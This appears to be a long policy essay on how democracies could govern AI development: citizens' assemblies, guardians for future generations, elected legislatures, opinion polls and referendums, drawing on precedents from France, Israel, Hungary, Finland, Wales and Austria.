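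France spent unusually heavily on its convention, but its disappointing result was typical. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) finds that national climate assemblies have had limited influence so far, possibly because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their normal policymaking. If an AI assembly fared the same way, a proposal to fund safety research would be much more likely to succeed than a limit on the size of training runs. Most of the people now calling for assemblies want limits, so that outcome would disappoint them.

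### Who accepts the invitation

Joining an assembly is voluntary, and the people who agree differ from those who decline. The French members broadly matched the population in their political leanings but were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people. Managers and professionals made up 14% of the members and 9% of the population, while skilled industrial workers made up 8% of the members and 13% of the population.

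Inviting more people does not correct the bias that arises when some people are more likely to accept than others. Suppose half the public is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried, whether the organisers write to ten thousand households or a million. Quotas for age and education will not correct the imbalance either, unless worry is closely correlated with age or education.

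The organisers of the British climate assembly dealt with this by asking people about their attitudes to climate change and balancing the sample accordingly. Courant criticises the French organisers for not doing the same. An AI assembly could balance its members by how worried they are about AI and how much they use it, though this would not correct for traits that nobody thought to ask about.

Even if everyone invited agreed to come, a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a vote of 80 to 70 for a limit on training runs would be only weak evidence of which side most of the public would take.

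### Who picks the experts

The French prime minister appointed two people from think tanks to chair the committee that ran the convention, and they chose most of the committee's other members. The committee invited the expert speakers without always explaining its choices, and sometimes ignored convention members' requests for particular people. Speakers on the same topic took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence. According to Courant, a representative of the ecology ministry had 50 minutes in front of the whole convention, while someone from a think tank that wanted the economy to shrink had five.

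The committee's choice of topics may have mattered even more. The committee organised the five groups around how people use energy, so members hardly discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power, the country's main source of electricity.

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members nevertheless kept their freedom of choice. The members refused to discuss the carbon tax and ignored the organisers' advice on referendums, and some of their proposals were far from what most of the experts had suggested. Only seven of the 63 members who answered a survey about where ideas had come from said the committee had proposed measures they had not thought of themselves. This is reassuring about what the committee presented, but the members could not easily have noticed what it had left out.

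Choosing speakers would be harder for an AI assembly, because many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that built them. Organisers could let developers and their critics each nominate speakers, give both sides equal time, and have the speakers question one another in front of the members. They would also have to tell members who paid each speaker. The French organisers did not consistently distinguish academic experts from advocates.

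### Pressure to agree

An assembly needs some willingness to compromise, or it will never produce a report. In France, compromise seems to have gone too far. The facilitators avoided conflict and preferred seeking consensus to holding votes along the way. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier account by observers of the convention, describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left "little room for expressing dissent".

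The final votes made disagreement even harder. Members learned the rules only a few hours beforehand and had to vote on the proposals in 44 blocks, some with as many as 13 proposals. Anyone who disliked one proposal had to oppose its whole block or let the proposal through. Members approved 42 of the blocks with at least 85% support, although each had helped draft only about a fifth of the proposals and mostly relied on other groups for the rest.

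Some of that reliance was reasonable, since the members had come to trust one another. But votes like these are weak evidence that nearly everyone had studied each proposal and agreed with it. A survey of the general public found support above 65% for every measure the convention had considered sending to a referendum. The members therefore seem to have been right about the direction of public opinion, but public support was weaker than their near-unanimous votes suggested.

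Experts disagree sharply about the risk of losing control of AI, so near-unanimity in a citizens' assembly on AI should raise suspicion. A government would learn more from separate, secret votes on each proposal and a report in which the minority explained its reasons.

### What campaigners want for AI

Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, argued for AI assemblies in 2023 with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The 2026 essays describe two different jobs for the public.

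In August, Landemore proposed that the public write a global constitution for AI, a statement of what people want the technology to do and what it must never do. The work would have three tiers, and each slower tier could correct the faster ones.

1. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their AI models to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
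2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. This has worked on a small scale in Taiwan, where Tang describes 447 people debating fake celebrity adverts in 44 virtual rooms.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The United Nations would convene it.

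Landemore would prefer to start with the assemblies and proposes holding the consultation first only because time may be short. Landemore admits that the platforms' users may not represent humanity and that the models could distort what people told them. The Economist compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those documents and corrected the exclusion. That correction took more than a century in some countries, and there may not be that much time with AI. The companies would also be running the first consultation on their own conduct.

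The constitution would be binding only in the sense that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court could enforce it, but a government that ignored it might lose its reputation, its place in joint safety research or its access to chips. The threat of losing access to chips would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

In September, Landemore and Tang gave their independent global assembly a more urgent job, helping rivals slow down together.

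Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug, a British campaign, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should be developed. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the campaign in late 2025. In early 2026 it helped to organise a march past AI companies' London offices. The march drew about 300 people at its peak and was the largest AI protest in Britain up to then.

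Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* says the group used to tell audiences that the French had "really nailed it", and then watched Macron reject proposals. This may be one reason Pull the Plug is asking for more than a promise. Parliament could pass a law requiring ministers to carry out an assembly's decisions, although a later Parliament could repeal it.

### Could an assembly help rivals trust each other?

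Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the race being a stag hunt, in which each side would slow down if it were sure the others would. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down has an expected value of 10*p*, so it should slow down when *p* is above 40%. An assembly could raise *p* above 40% by making the rival's promise more believable.

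More participants make it harder. With five companies, each has to rely on the other four. If each of those four is independently 75% likely to keep its word, the chance that they all do is only about 32% (0.75⁴), and a company with the same values should race.

Assurance would achieve nothing if racing against a rival that had slowed down were worth 12 to the government, because the winner would dominate for decades. The government would then do better by racing whatever the rival did, even with perfect proof of the rival's restraint. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, sounds like this case. Politicians say such things to look strong in negotiations, and Trump also accepted that there could be guardrails. But if he meant the remark, an assembly would first have to persuade him that winning was worth less than he thought.

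Where the stag hunt does fit, Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification and a witness all sides believe. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which could help with verification. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and set the thresholds they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they selected. That overstates the case, given AISI's work, but AISI belongs to one government, and Beijing has no particular reason to trust it.

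An assembly could not fill this gap by doing inspections itself. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. On this view, an assembly could set limits on AI development in advance, then later hear the inspectors' findings and say publicly whether the companies had stayed within those limits. The companies would at least no longer choose the limits themselves.

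It is less clear that rival governments would believe the assembly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms treaties mainly through their own satellites and inspectors. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) applies the lessons of nuclear verification to AI and also proposes an exchange between technical experts. A government that can send its own experts has little need for lay witnesses. If it can't send experts, it would have to wonder whether the assembly's Chinese members felt free to contradict their government, or whether its American members had heard mostly from American companies.

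The French convention dealt with only one country and met partly in front of cameras, yet in a survey a few months after it reported, 74% of the people who had heard of it doubted that its members were representative. A global assembly would face more suspicion, and drawing a fair sample of humanity is also difficult.

A public verdict might still be useful inside a country. A president who wanted to slow AI development could cite it when accused of weakness, and a company that broke its word would find it harder to deny having done so. But an assembly independent of every government has no power to enter a data centre, so it could confirm that Chinese and American developers had slowed down only if both governments had already agreed to let inspectors in.

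## Guardians for future generations

Citizens' assemblies draw their members by lot from people alive at the time. Someone who will be born in 2100 cannot sit in one now, vote, refuse consent or comment on an environmental impact statement. If people permanently lose control of very capable AI systems in the 2030s, she will live with the consequences, and most of the people whose decisions led to that loss will be dead. A guardian for future generations would speak for people like her. Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set one up, and Finland gave part of the job to a parliamentary committee.

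### What a guardian would protect

Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, calls the bias of democratic laws towards the living "presentism" and gives four causes. People prefer benefits that come sooner. Democratic thinkers have long held that those affected by a law are its best judges, and only living people can report how a law affects them. Politicians hold office for a few years and want results within that time. Older voters are numerous, and children cannot vote. Thompson thinks the bias is partly a virtue, since a government that answers to living voters is less likely to sacrifice them in pursuit of a utopia.

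According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), democracies provide better for later generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, public finances and early education. Since elections seem to serve future generations better than the alternatives, a guardian would supplement them.

In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) appeal to the all-affected principle, the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. People not yet born cannot have a say themselves, so a guardian is the nearest substitute.

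It is harder to say how much future people's interests should count. John and MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, and that each of them matters as much as anyone alive. Even at 1,000 to one, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of eight million future lives, compared with the 8,000 living people in Häggström's calculation. A guardian who reasoned like this would support almost any delay that reduced the risk, however much the delay harmed people alive today. Many philosophers would object that someone who is never born has not lost anything.

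People who will be born raise a related puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. The choice between fast and slow AI development affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so the two choices would have produced different populations. A woman who has a hard life after the fast choice cannot complain that the slow one would have been better for her, because under the slow one she would not have existed. A common reply is that whoever lives in 2100 will have rights, and people today can act in ways that will violate those rights, even though nobody yet knows who will hold them.

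Thompson avoids the puzzle by giving the guardian a narrower job. Present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave their successors at least as much capacity to govern themselves as they have now. A more demanding version would have them increase that capacity until doing so began to reduce their own control. Neither version requires a forecast of what people will want, because the citizens of 2100 will need some way of making decisions whether or not they care about, for example, national parks.

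The idea fits loss of control over AI very well. People who could no longer direct the most capable systems would have lost the power to decide, whatever their values. The idea applies much less to a cyberattack that closes a hospital for a week, or to job losses that leave democratic institutions intact. Extinction is an odd case because it would leave no later citizens for the trustee to represent. A trustee could still oppose it for the sake of the living, or because human flourishing is worth continuing, but would then be defending a value rather than representing future citizens.

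### A representative nobody can dismiss

The main objection is that future people cannot appoint a guardian, give instructions or dismiss one who does the job badly. The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that such officials may use posterity as a "convenient and self-righteous way to avoid their duties to contemporaries". With AI, one guardian could say that people in 2100 need a ban on superintelligence and another that they need the cures it might find, and the people they claim to represent couldn't contradict either of them.

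*Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* repeats a reply that González-Ricoy first made with Axel Gosseries, which compares future people to an unconscious patient. A doctor may treat the patient without her consent because the treatment protects her interests, and a guardian may act for future people without their authorisation for the same reason. The comparison helps, but the patient is better off in two ways. Her doctor knows roughly what she needs, and if she was enrolled in an emergency trial while unconscious, the American rule lets her leave when she wakes up, whereas a person born after an irreversible mistake cannot undo it.

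The Blog of the APA lists three other replies, which change what representation means. A guardian might count as a representative because the relevant audience, such as a court, accepts the guardian as one. Young people might stand in for the unborn because they share some of their interests. Or an independent expert might represent the unborn by acting as they would in the same circumstances. The second reply seems the strongest for the next few decades, since a ten-year-old in 2026 has good reason to care about 2090. It gets weaker for the more distant future, because nobody alive today has a personal stake in 2300.

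*Who should represent future generations in climate planning* (2022) instead proposes choosing representatives by criteria that future people could hypothetically accept. It argues that this would make the representatives more effective as well as more legitimate. Such criteria would at least rule out an AI executive with a financial stake in the outcome. But someone alive today has to write the criteria, so hypothetical agreement is as weak here as it is in the case for consent.

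Thompson concedes that no constituent will ever hold a trustee to account, and relies on the role itself to shape how trustees think. People who take a job with a clear duty often come to see things as the job requires, as defence lawyers do. Thompson suggests giving the role to either a commission of experts or a citizens' assembly, and thinks an assembly would have more legitimacy because its members are at least ordinary citizens, as most future people will be.

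The objection also weakens as the guardian's powers shrink. If an official only publishes opinions, the decision stays with politicians whom living voters can remove. An official who could veto laws would need much stronger authority. A tight mandate and close parliamentary supervision would supply some of it but, as González-Ricoy points out, would also expose the guardian to the electoral pressure the office was meant to escape.

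### Speaking as people of the future

In a 2017 experiment for a programme called Future Design, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues in Japan tested whether the role changes what people choose. Groups of three played a game in sequence, with each group representing one generation. A group could take more money and reduce what the next group could earn, or take less and leave the next group's possible earnings unchanged. In some groups, one player was assigned to negotiate for later generations. Of those groups, 60% chose the option that protected their successors, compared with 28% of groups without a negotiator.

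That is a large effect for such an easy change, but it is less impressive when one bad choice can cause lasting harm. If each of five successive generations had a 60% chance of choosing well, the chance that all five did would be about 8%. If each had a 28% chance, it would be about 0.2%.

In 2015 residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, also used the method outside the laboratory, to draw up proposals for the town's future up to 2060. Some groups worked as present-day residents, while others imagined that they already lived in 2060 and made proposals from that viewpoint. When the two sides negotiated a joint list, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the 2060 groups.

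The town's experience is weaker evidence than the game. Players in the game knew exactly how much each choice would take from the next group, while the residents of Yahaba had to guess. The residents also chose measures for a plan, which is easier than paying for them, and they may have sensed what the organisers hoped to see. Together, the two exercises suggest that people give their successors more weight when asked to represent them. Judging correctly what those successors will need is a separate problem, and for AI it is the harder one. A developer's board could still spend an afternoon on the exercise before a large training run.

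### Four offices

| Office | Strongest power | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could delay it | Up to 4 staff, about €400,000 a year | Vacant after one term, then abolished |
| Hungary's commissioner, 2008–2011 | Court action against polluters, suspension of some official decisions | About 40 staff | Became a deputy in a larger office |
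| Finland's committee, since 1993 | Reports and advice to parliament | 17 members of parliament | Still operating |
| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | Reviews of public bodies, with published recommendations | About 20 staff | Still operating |

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commissioner for future generations in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, explain that Shoham received nearly all draft legislation, could attend committee debates and could demand documents from ministries and state companies. Shoham's real power was the ability to delay legislation, because the commissioner decided how long to spend collecting data and writing an opinion, which could hold up a budget bill with a deadline.

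The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes Shoham, the commissioner, as saying that the authority was "rarely invoked", and then only behind the scenes. A threat can still work if no one carries it out. Rose and Hoffmann count 166 legislative initiatives by the office, of which 93 succeeded. Its main concerns included the coastline, pensions and preventive medicine. Some of the 93 might have passed anyway, but it is a strong record for five people. Shoham's view of the job was close to Thompson's, and he tried to block decisions that would severely narrow later generations' choices instead of guessing what they would choose.

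When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post empty. Rose and Hoffmann date the formal abolition to 2010, though other accounts give 2007. Members complained about the cost and the commissioner's authority to interfere in their work. The office cost €400,000 a year, so the first complaint is hard to take seriously. One member made the more substantial objection that the office had confused supplying facts with deciding "what is good and what is bad", which was the job of elected politicians.

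Hungary's commissioner had more direct powers but a narrower subject. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, notes that despite the commissioner's title, the law made the office responsible for the right to a healthy environment. The first holder, Sándor Fülöp, could call on anyone illegally damaging the environment to stop, and could ask a court to order it. According to material published by the OECD, the commissioner could also suspend official decisions that risked irreversible damage. The office had about 40 people by the end of 2008, according to CONVERGE, a research project. Krajnyák says Fülöp seldom used the powers against polluters, partly because they resembled those of a government agency.

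In 2012 a new constitution merged the office into that of a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with the guardian as a deputy. Fülöp had challenged the change in the Constitutional Court, but the case passed to the new chief commissioner, who dropped it. The IOI's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office* (2012) reports that Fülöp resigned that August. The deputy can no longer go to the Constitutional Court directly and has to ask the chief commissioner to do so. In *Recent development/climate litigation*, the present deputy, Bándi, describes twice asking, without success, for a challenge to laws that weakened environmental protection.

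The weaker office has still helped to get laws struck down. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells, in a case brought by the country's president, who had used the deputy's arguments. In June 2025, after taking the deputy's opinion into account, the court annulled Hungary's target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030. The country had already met the target in 2023, so the law required no further cuts now and left the burden to later generations. The court gave parliament until 30 June 2026 to replace it. Bándi, writing in spring 2026, had seen no proposal from the government and expected the old target to disappear from the law without a replacement.

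Finland's Committee for the Future has no power to block decisions, and it is hard to name a law that it stopped. Krajnyák describes it as a think tank, usually made up of senior politicians, that reports on long-term prospects and advises other committees. Because its members are elected, voters can dismiss them, which partly answers the objection about accountability. But they also have the same reasons as other politicians to care about the next election.

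The Welsh commissioner works under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long term. A body that receives a formal recommendation from the commissioner must take reasonable steps to follow it unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. According to AJBH, the Hungarian commissioner's office, the Welsh commissioner has about 20 staff. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a £1.4 billion motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as reasons, so Howe's opposition may or may not have affected the decision. The Act has been less useful in court. In the same year, a judge refused to block a school closure under the Act, regarding its duties as too general for that purpose.

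### Strong offices and short lives

John and MacAskill conclude from the experience of Israel and Hungary that guardians with a veto or similar power are currently "too partisan to survive an election cycle". They would start with research institutes, advisory assemblies and impact statements. Their most ambitious idea, an upper house of parliament that acts only for future generations, would come later. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades afterwards.

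These are just two cases, and only Israel's fits well. Hungary's government merged its ombudsmen for civil rights and national minorities into the same new office, so it did not single out the guardian for being a nuisance. Weak bodies can be abolished too. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the office could only give advice and had produced about 750 studies.

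Central banks and constitutional courts are unelected and often frustrate governments, but they last because they have living defenders, such as investors who fear inflation or citizens who want their rights enforced. A guardian's constituents are not yet born, so they cannot protest when a government closes the office. González-Ricoy adds that an ordinary law usually creates the office, so an ordinary majority can remove it, as the Knesset did. An office that obstructs the government is therefore most at risk when it is also easy to abolish and has no organised supporters. Hungary's constitution now provides for its deputy, whom parliament elects by a two-thirds majority, and the post has survived the loss of most of its powers.

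A guardian for AI could seek allies among people alive today. Parents, student groups and workers early in their careers all have a stake in how things stand in the 2060s, and Shoham's decision to speak for living children as well as the unborn eased the apparent conflict between generations. The risk is that the allies' present interests displace those of future generations.

*Designing institutions for future generations* (Gonzalez Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016) distinguishes specialised offices like these from reforms that make ordinary institutions treat the future better. A government that expected its guardian to be abolished could put more effort into such reforms. For instance, it could require every environmental impact statement to cover effects more than 25 years away, a duty that does not depend on a single official keeping the job.

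### The United Nations and the European Union

The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is a non-binding commitment by governments to take account of later generations, and countries are due to review their progress in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The Secretary-General had also proposed a special envoy for future generations. The declaration only took note of the idea, and the Blog of the APA still described the envoy as a proposal in February 2025.

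In late 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made one commissioner, Glenn Micallef, responsible for intergenerational fairness, along with youth, culture and sport. In 2025 the Commission asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to advise it on a strategy for intergenerational fairness. Unlike Shoham, Micallef is part of the executive, so he can argue from the inside with the colleagues who handle AI policy, but he is not independent of it.

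### What a guardian could do about AI

These institutions have done little about AI, and none has delayed a training run or a release. The Israeli commissioner's remit included technology, but the office closed long before frontier AI existed. Finland's committee questioned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, at a hearing in 2021 as a way to learn about the technology rather than control it. The Hungarian deputy could probably take up a data centre's water use but has no obvious role in what the models do. The Welsh commissioner supervises public bodies, which do not include any frontier developer.

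A new guardian could have the most influence on the danger thresholds that developers set for themselves. Developers write these in advance, so an outsider has time to study them and publish an objection. For example, the guardian could ask OpenAI why a model that reaches the company's Critical level should lead to extra safeguards instead of a halt, and whether the answer would satisfy someone living with the result in 2100. Publishing objections costs little and requires no veto power, though a company can ignore them.

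A power to delay suits the start of a training run and the release of a model, because each has a date. Thompson would let trustees temporarily stop an action that threatened future self-government, subject to review by judges. For AI, a law might give the guardian 30 days to publish an opinion before a developer went ahead. American companies may now offer the government early access to a model for the same period. Delay works badly for a company's internal use of models, which goes on every day. The guardian would need information about that use, and the Israeli law is a poor precedent because it covered only public bodies.

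Standing to sue would matter most for data centres, because they already have permits that a court can review. In Hungary's present system, the deputy can seek to intervene in court cases about environmental protection, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*. A guardian with a similar right would not have to prove a personal injury, which the man who sued over his fears about the Large Hadron Collider failed to do. But a judge could enforce only existing legal duties, and US law imposes hardly any on training runs.

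A national guardian would have little influence over the pace of the whole field. Delaying one company's model for a month would do little for people born in 2100 if a rival abroad released a similar one in the meantime. Thompson would let trustees in different countries make agreements with one another, if their legislatures approved, because nobody knows which countries the descendants of today's citizens will live in. American and Chinese guardians could publish a joint opinion on that basis, if both governments allowed it.

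## The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, but they can't remove a citizens' assembly or a guardian. Defenders of elected government therefore argue that a country wanting to control its AI companies should do so through its existing parliament.

In *The Epistemic Appeal of Representative Democracy*, Landa and Pevnick (2022) define representative democracy by regular elections in which opposition parties can compete. They think it makes better decisions and keeps the peace better than direct democracy, rule by people chosen by lot, or rule by the best qualified.

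### What a legislature can do

Nearly every adult citizen can vote in parliamentary elections, including the many who would decline an invitation to a citizens' assembly. France's climate convention had about 150 members, while tens of millions of people vote in a French parliamentary election.

A parliament can also tax or fine a developer, forbid a training run, or force the developer to hand over test results, and courts will enforce the law. A single American export-control order in June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market. No citizens' assembly or guardian has had a comparable effect on an AI company.

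Finally, a legislature has to weigh AI against everything else it is responsible for. An assembly that meets only to discuss AI can recommend a two-year pause without deciding what to tell patients waiting for a drug that AI might have found, or how to respond if a rival's army gains an advantage. Ministers answer for all of these consequences at the next election. Congress made this kind of judgement in 1983, when it stopped funding the breeder reactor demonstration plant. It only had to refuse a budget, because the breeder programme depended on public money. Stopping frontier AI, which is mostly privately funded, would take a new law.

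Another reason, given in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), is that people are more likely to accept power as rightful if the rules come from a body their political community already treats as authoritative. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, may make those decisions fairer, but it cannot justify Meta's power to make them. An assembly that OpenAI convened to discuss its own models would have the same weakness, but one that a parliament created by law might not.

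### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), Cristina Lafont made the best-known case against giving power to randomly chosen citizens. She mainly objects that everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) explains that a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made, given time and information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about reactors does not, provided she chose a representative who shares her attitude to risk.

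Suppose a citizens' assembly votes 65 to 35 to allow larger training runs. A citizen who was not there knows that only some members shared her values, and she doesn't know how those members voted. Lafont concludes that the citizen has no more reason to trust the majority than the minority. She also cannot punish the assembly's members. Lafont and Urbinati point out in *Why Citizens' Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power* that elected politicians who ignore voters risk losing office, while assembly members never stand for re-election and receive no instructions from voters.

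The claim about the majority seems too strong. If the sample is fair and the citizen doesn't know how she differs from other people, she would have had a 65% chance of being in the majority. Lafont accepts a similar point from the political theorist Robert Goodin, that someone who follows majority rule because it will most often give her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But people usually know something about how they differ from others. A citizen with unusual religious convictions cannot assume that the 65% applies to her, and the odds after a vote of 52 to 48 would reassure almost nobody.

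Lafont also makes an argument that does not depend on the odds. People can make a decision their own only if they know the reasons for it, because those reasons commit them to other things. If they hear only the result, they can obey it without having been persuaded. In Lafont's example, someone might permit editing the genes of human embryos because they think it is harmless, or because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. An assembly might likewise allow a training run because it thinks the model will be harmless, or because it thinks possible cures are worth some danger. Only the second reason could also justify a more dangerous model next year.

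Landemore thinks that representatives who resemble the public can replace representatives the public chooses. The lecture *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* (Landemore 2025) compares elections to a market in which politicians sell policies to voters, and prefers a "jury model" in which randomly chosen citizens take turns making law. Landemore argues that elected politicians tend to live and think alike, so they miss things that a sample of the public would notice. On voters' power to remove representatives, Vandamme reports in *Citizens’ assemblies and accountability* that Landemore regards accountability as secondary, because a democracy must include people equally before it looks for ways to make its representatives answer for what they do. In the lecture, Landemore acknowledges the worry about losing electoral accountability and suggests combining an elected chamber with one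 drawn by lot.

Lafont has answered the argument from resemblance in replies to other critics. A sample that resembles a divided public must itself be divided, so some of its members will disagree with any given citizen on the question at hand. Lafont cites a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, in which people accepted an assembly's conclusions more readily if they saw its members as like themselves. But the respondents also wanted the assembly to include people who shared the trait that mattered for its topic, so it was not enough for members to be ordinary citizens.

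Lafont and Urbinati also object to combining an elected chamber with an assembly chosen by lot, because one must prevail when they disagree. Either the assembly is only an adviser, or a few people chosen by chance can overrule everyone's representatives. They overlook a third option, in which the assembly could delay a law on AI but not block it. Britain's unelected House of Lords has this power over most bills, which it can delay for about a year.

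Vandamme suggests that voters could dissolve an assembly by petition, much as voters in Latvia, Slovakia and six Swiss cantons can force the early dissolution of an elected parliament. The members would then have a reason to stay close to public opinion, even where the evidence had convinced them that the public was wrong.

Elected governments also have trouble passing Lafont's test. An American who chose her senator for his views on abortion has little reason to expect him to share her views on AI. She can vote him out over AI, but then she loses his vote on abortion. Lafont does not want to leave everything to politicians between elections. She and Urbinati propose that assemblies review and improve proposals from the public, then send them either to a parliament, which must debate them, or to a referendum. Her argument supports denying assemblies the last word much better than it supports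 doing without them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Politicians can use opinion polls to learn what voters think about AI between elections. The polling organisations Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup have asked the public about AI, as have Anthropic (2026) and the Future of Life Institute.

| Poll of US adults | Date | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
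| Anthropic | November–December 2025 | 51,993 | Should the government play a role in regulating AI? | 71% yes |
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it fast even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop fast |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% fast and without regulation |

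Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute have a stake in the answers, but Pew and Gallup do not, and they got similar results. The parties also differ less on this than on most subjects. In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted a role for government, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. Only 15% of respondents in the survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

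These poll results depend a good deal on the questions asked. Gallup made respondents choose between safety and speed, and its question did not mention China or a delay to new medicines. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of people put curing diseases among their three main hopes for AI, so a question that mentioned slower cures would probably have found less support for slowing down. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never support building superhuman AI with people who would support it if it were proved safe. The two groups agree for now but would disagree once there was such a proof.

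Even the choice between having respondents tick boxes and having them rank options can make survey results misleading. In Anthropic's survey, 64% feared that AI would take people's jobs, but this figure can't be compared with the percentages for hopes to show that fear outweighs hope. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, explains that respondents could pick only three hopes from a list of 17, but marked every harm that worried them from a list of 20.

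Questions about a ban need especially careful wording. In an American experiment published in 1941, 75% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% of a similar group said it should forbid them. The two answers have the same practical effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Pollsters will probably find more opposition to building superintelligence if they ask whether companies should be allowed to build it than if they ask whether the government should forbid it.

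Polls are also a poor guide to which law to pass. Frazier observes that demand for AI regulation has surged, but people have not settled what kind they want or who should be responsible for it. The respondents in Anthropic's survey most wanted government action on privacy, child safety and companies' liability for harm. They worried more about criminals and governments misusing AI than about losing control of it. Congress could satisfy many of the 71% with a child-safety law that did not affect any large training run.

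### The gap between AI companies and everyone else

People's answers also depend on how soon they think AI will change their lives. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of American adults with those of Anthropic's staff. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

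*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports a sample of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, surveyed in August 2026. When the researchers fed the answers into an economic model, the median implied American growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual rate, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either number, neither of which should count as the respondents' serious prediction.

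The two groups reasoned in much the same way about unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs. The groups disagreed mostly about how capable AI would become and how much time it would save.

The staff may be wrong, since people who join an AI company tend to believe in its product. But they also see new models earlier than anyone else. If the staff are right, most voters are judging AI policy as if they had much more time than they do, and politicians who follow those voters will act late. The survey does not show what the public would want if it shared the staff's forecast. Some people might demand a halt, and others might want the discoveries sooner.

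### Putting the technology to a vote

A referendum answers part of Lafont's objection, because everyone can vote and each side has to persuade the whole country. It also separates one question from the rest of a party's programme. In a February 2026 *Crossed Wires* column for Daily Maverick, the South African writer Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a public vote on AI but admits, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper." Several countries had to decide what to ask voters about nuclear power.

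On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. The result was binding, and the plant never produced electricity. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have been voting against him rather than the reactor. Yet six months later his party won a general election with a larger share of the vote than before. Judging by the election alone, voters would have seemed content with a government whose nuclear policy they had just rejected.

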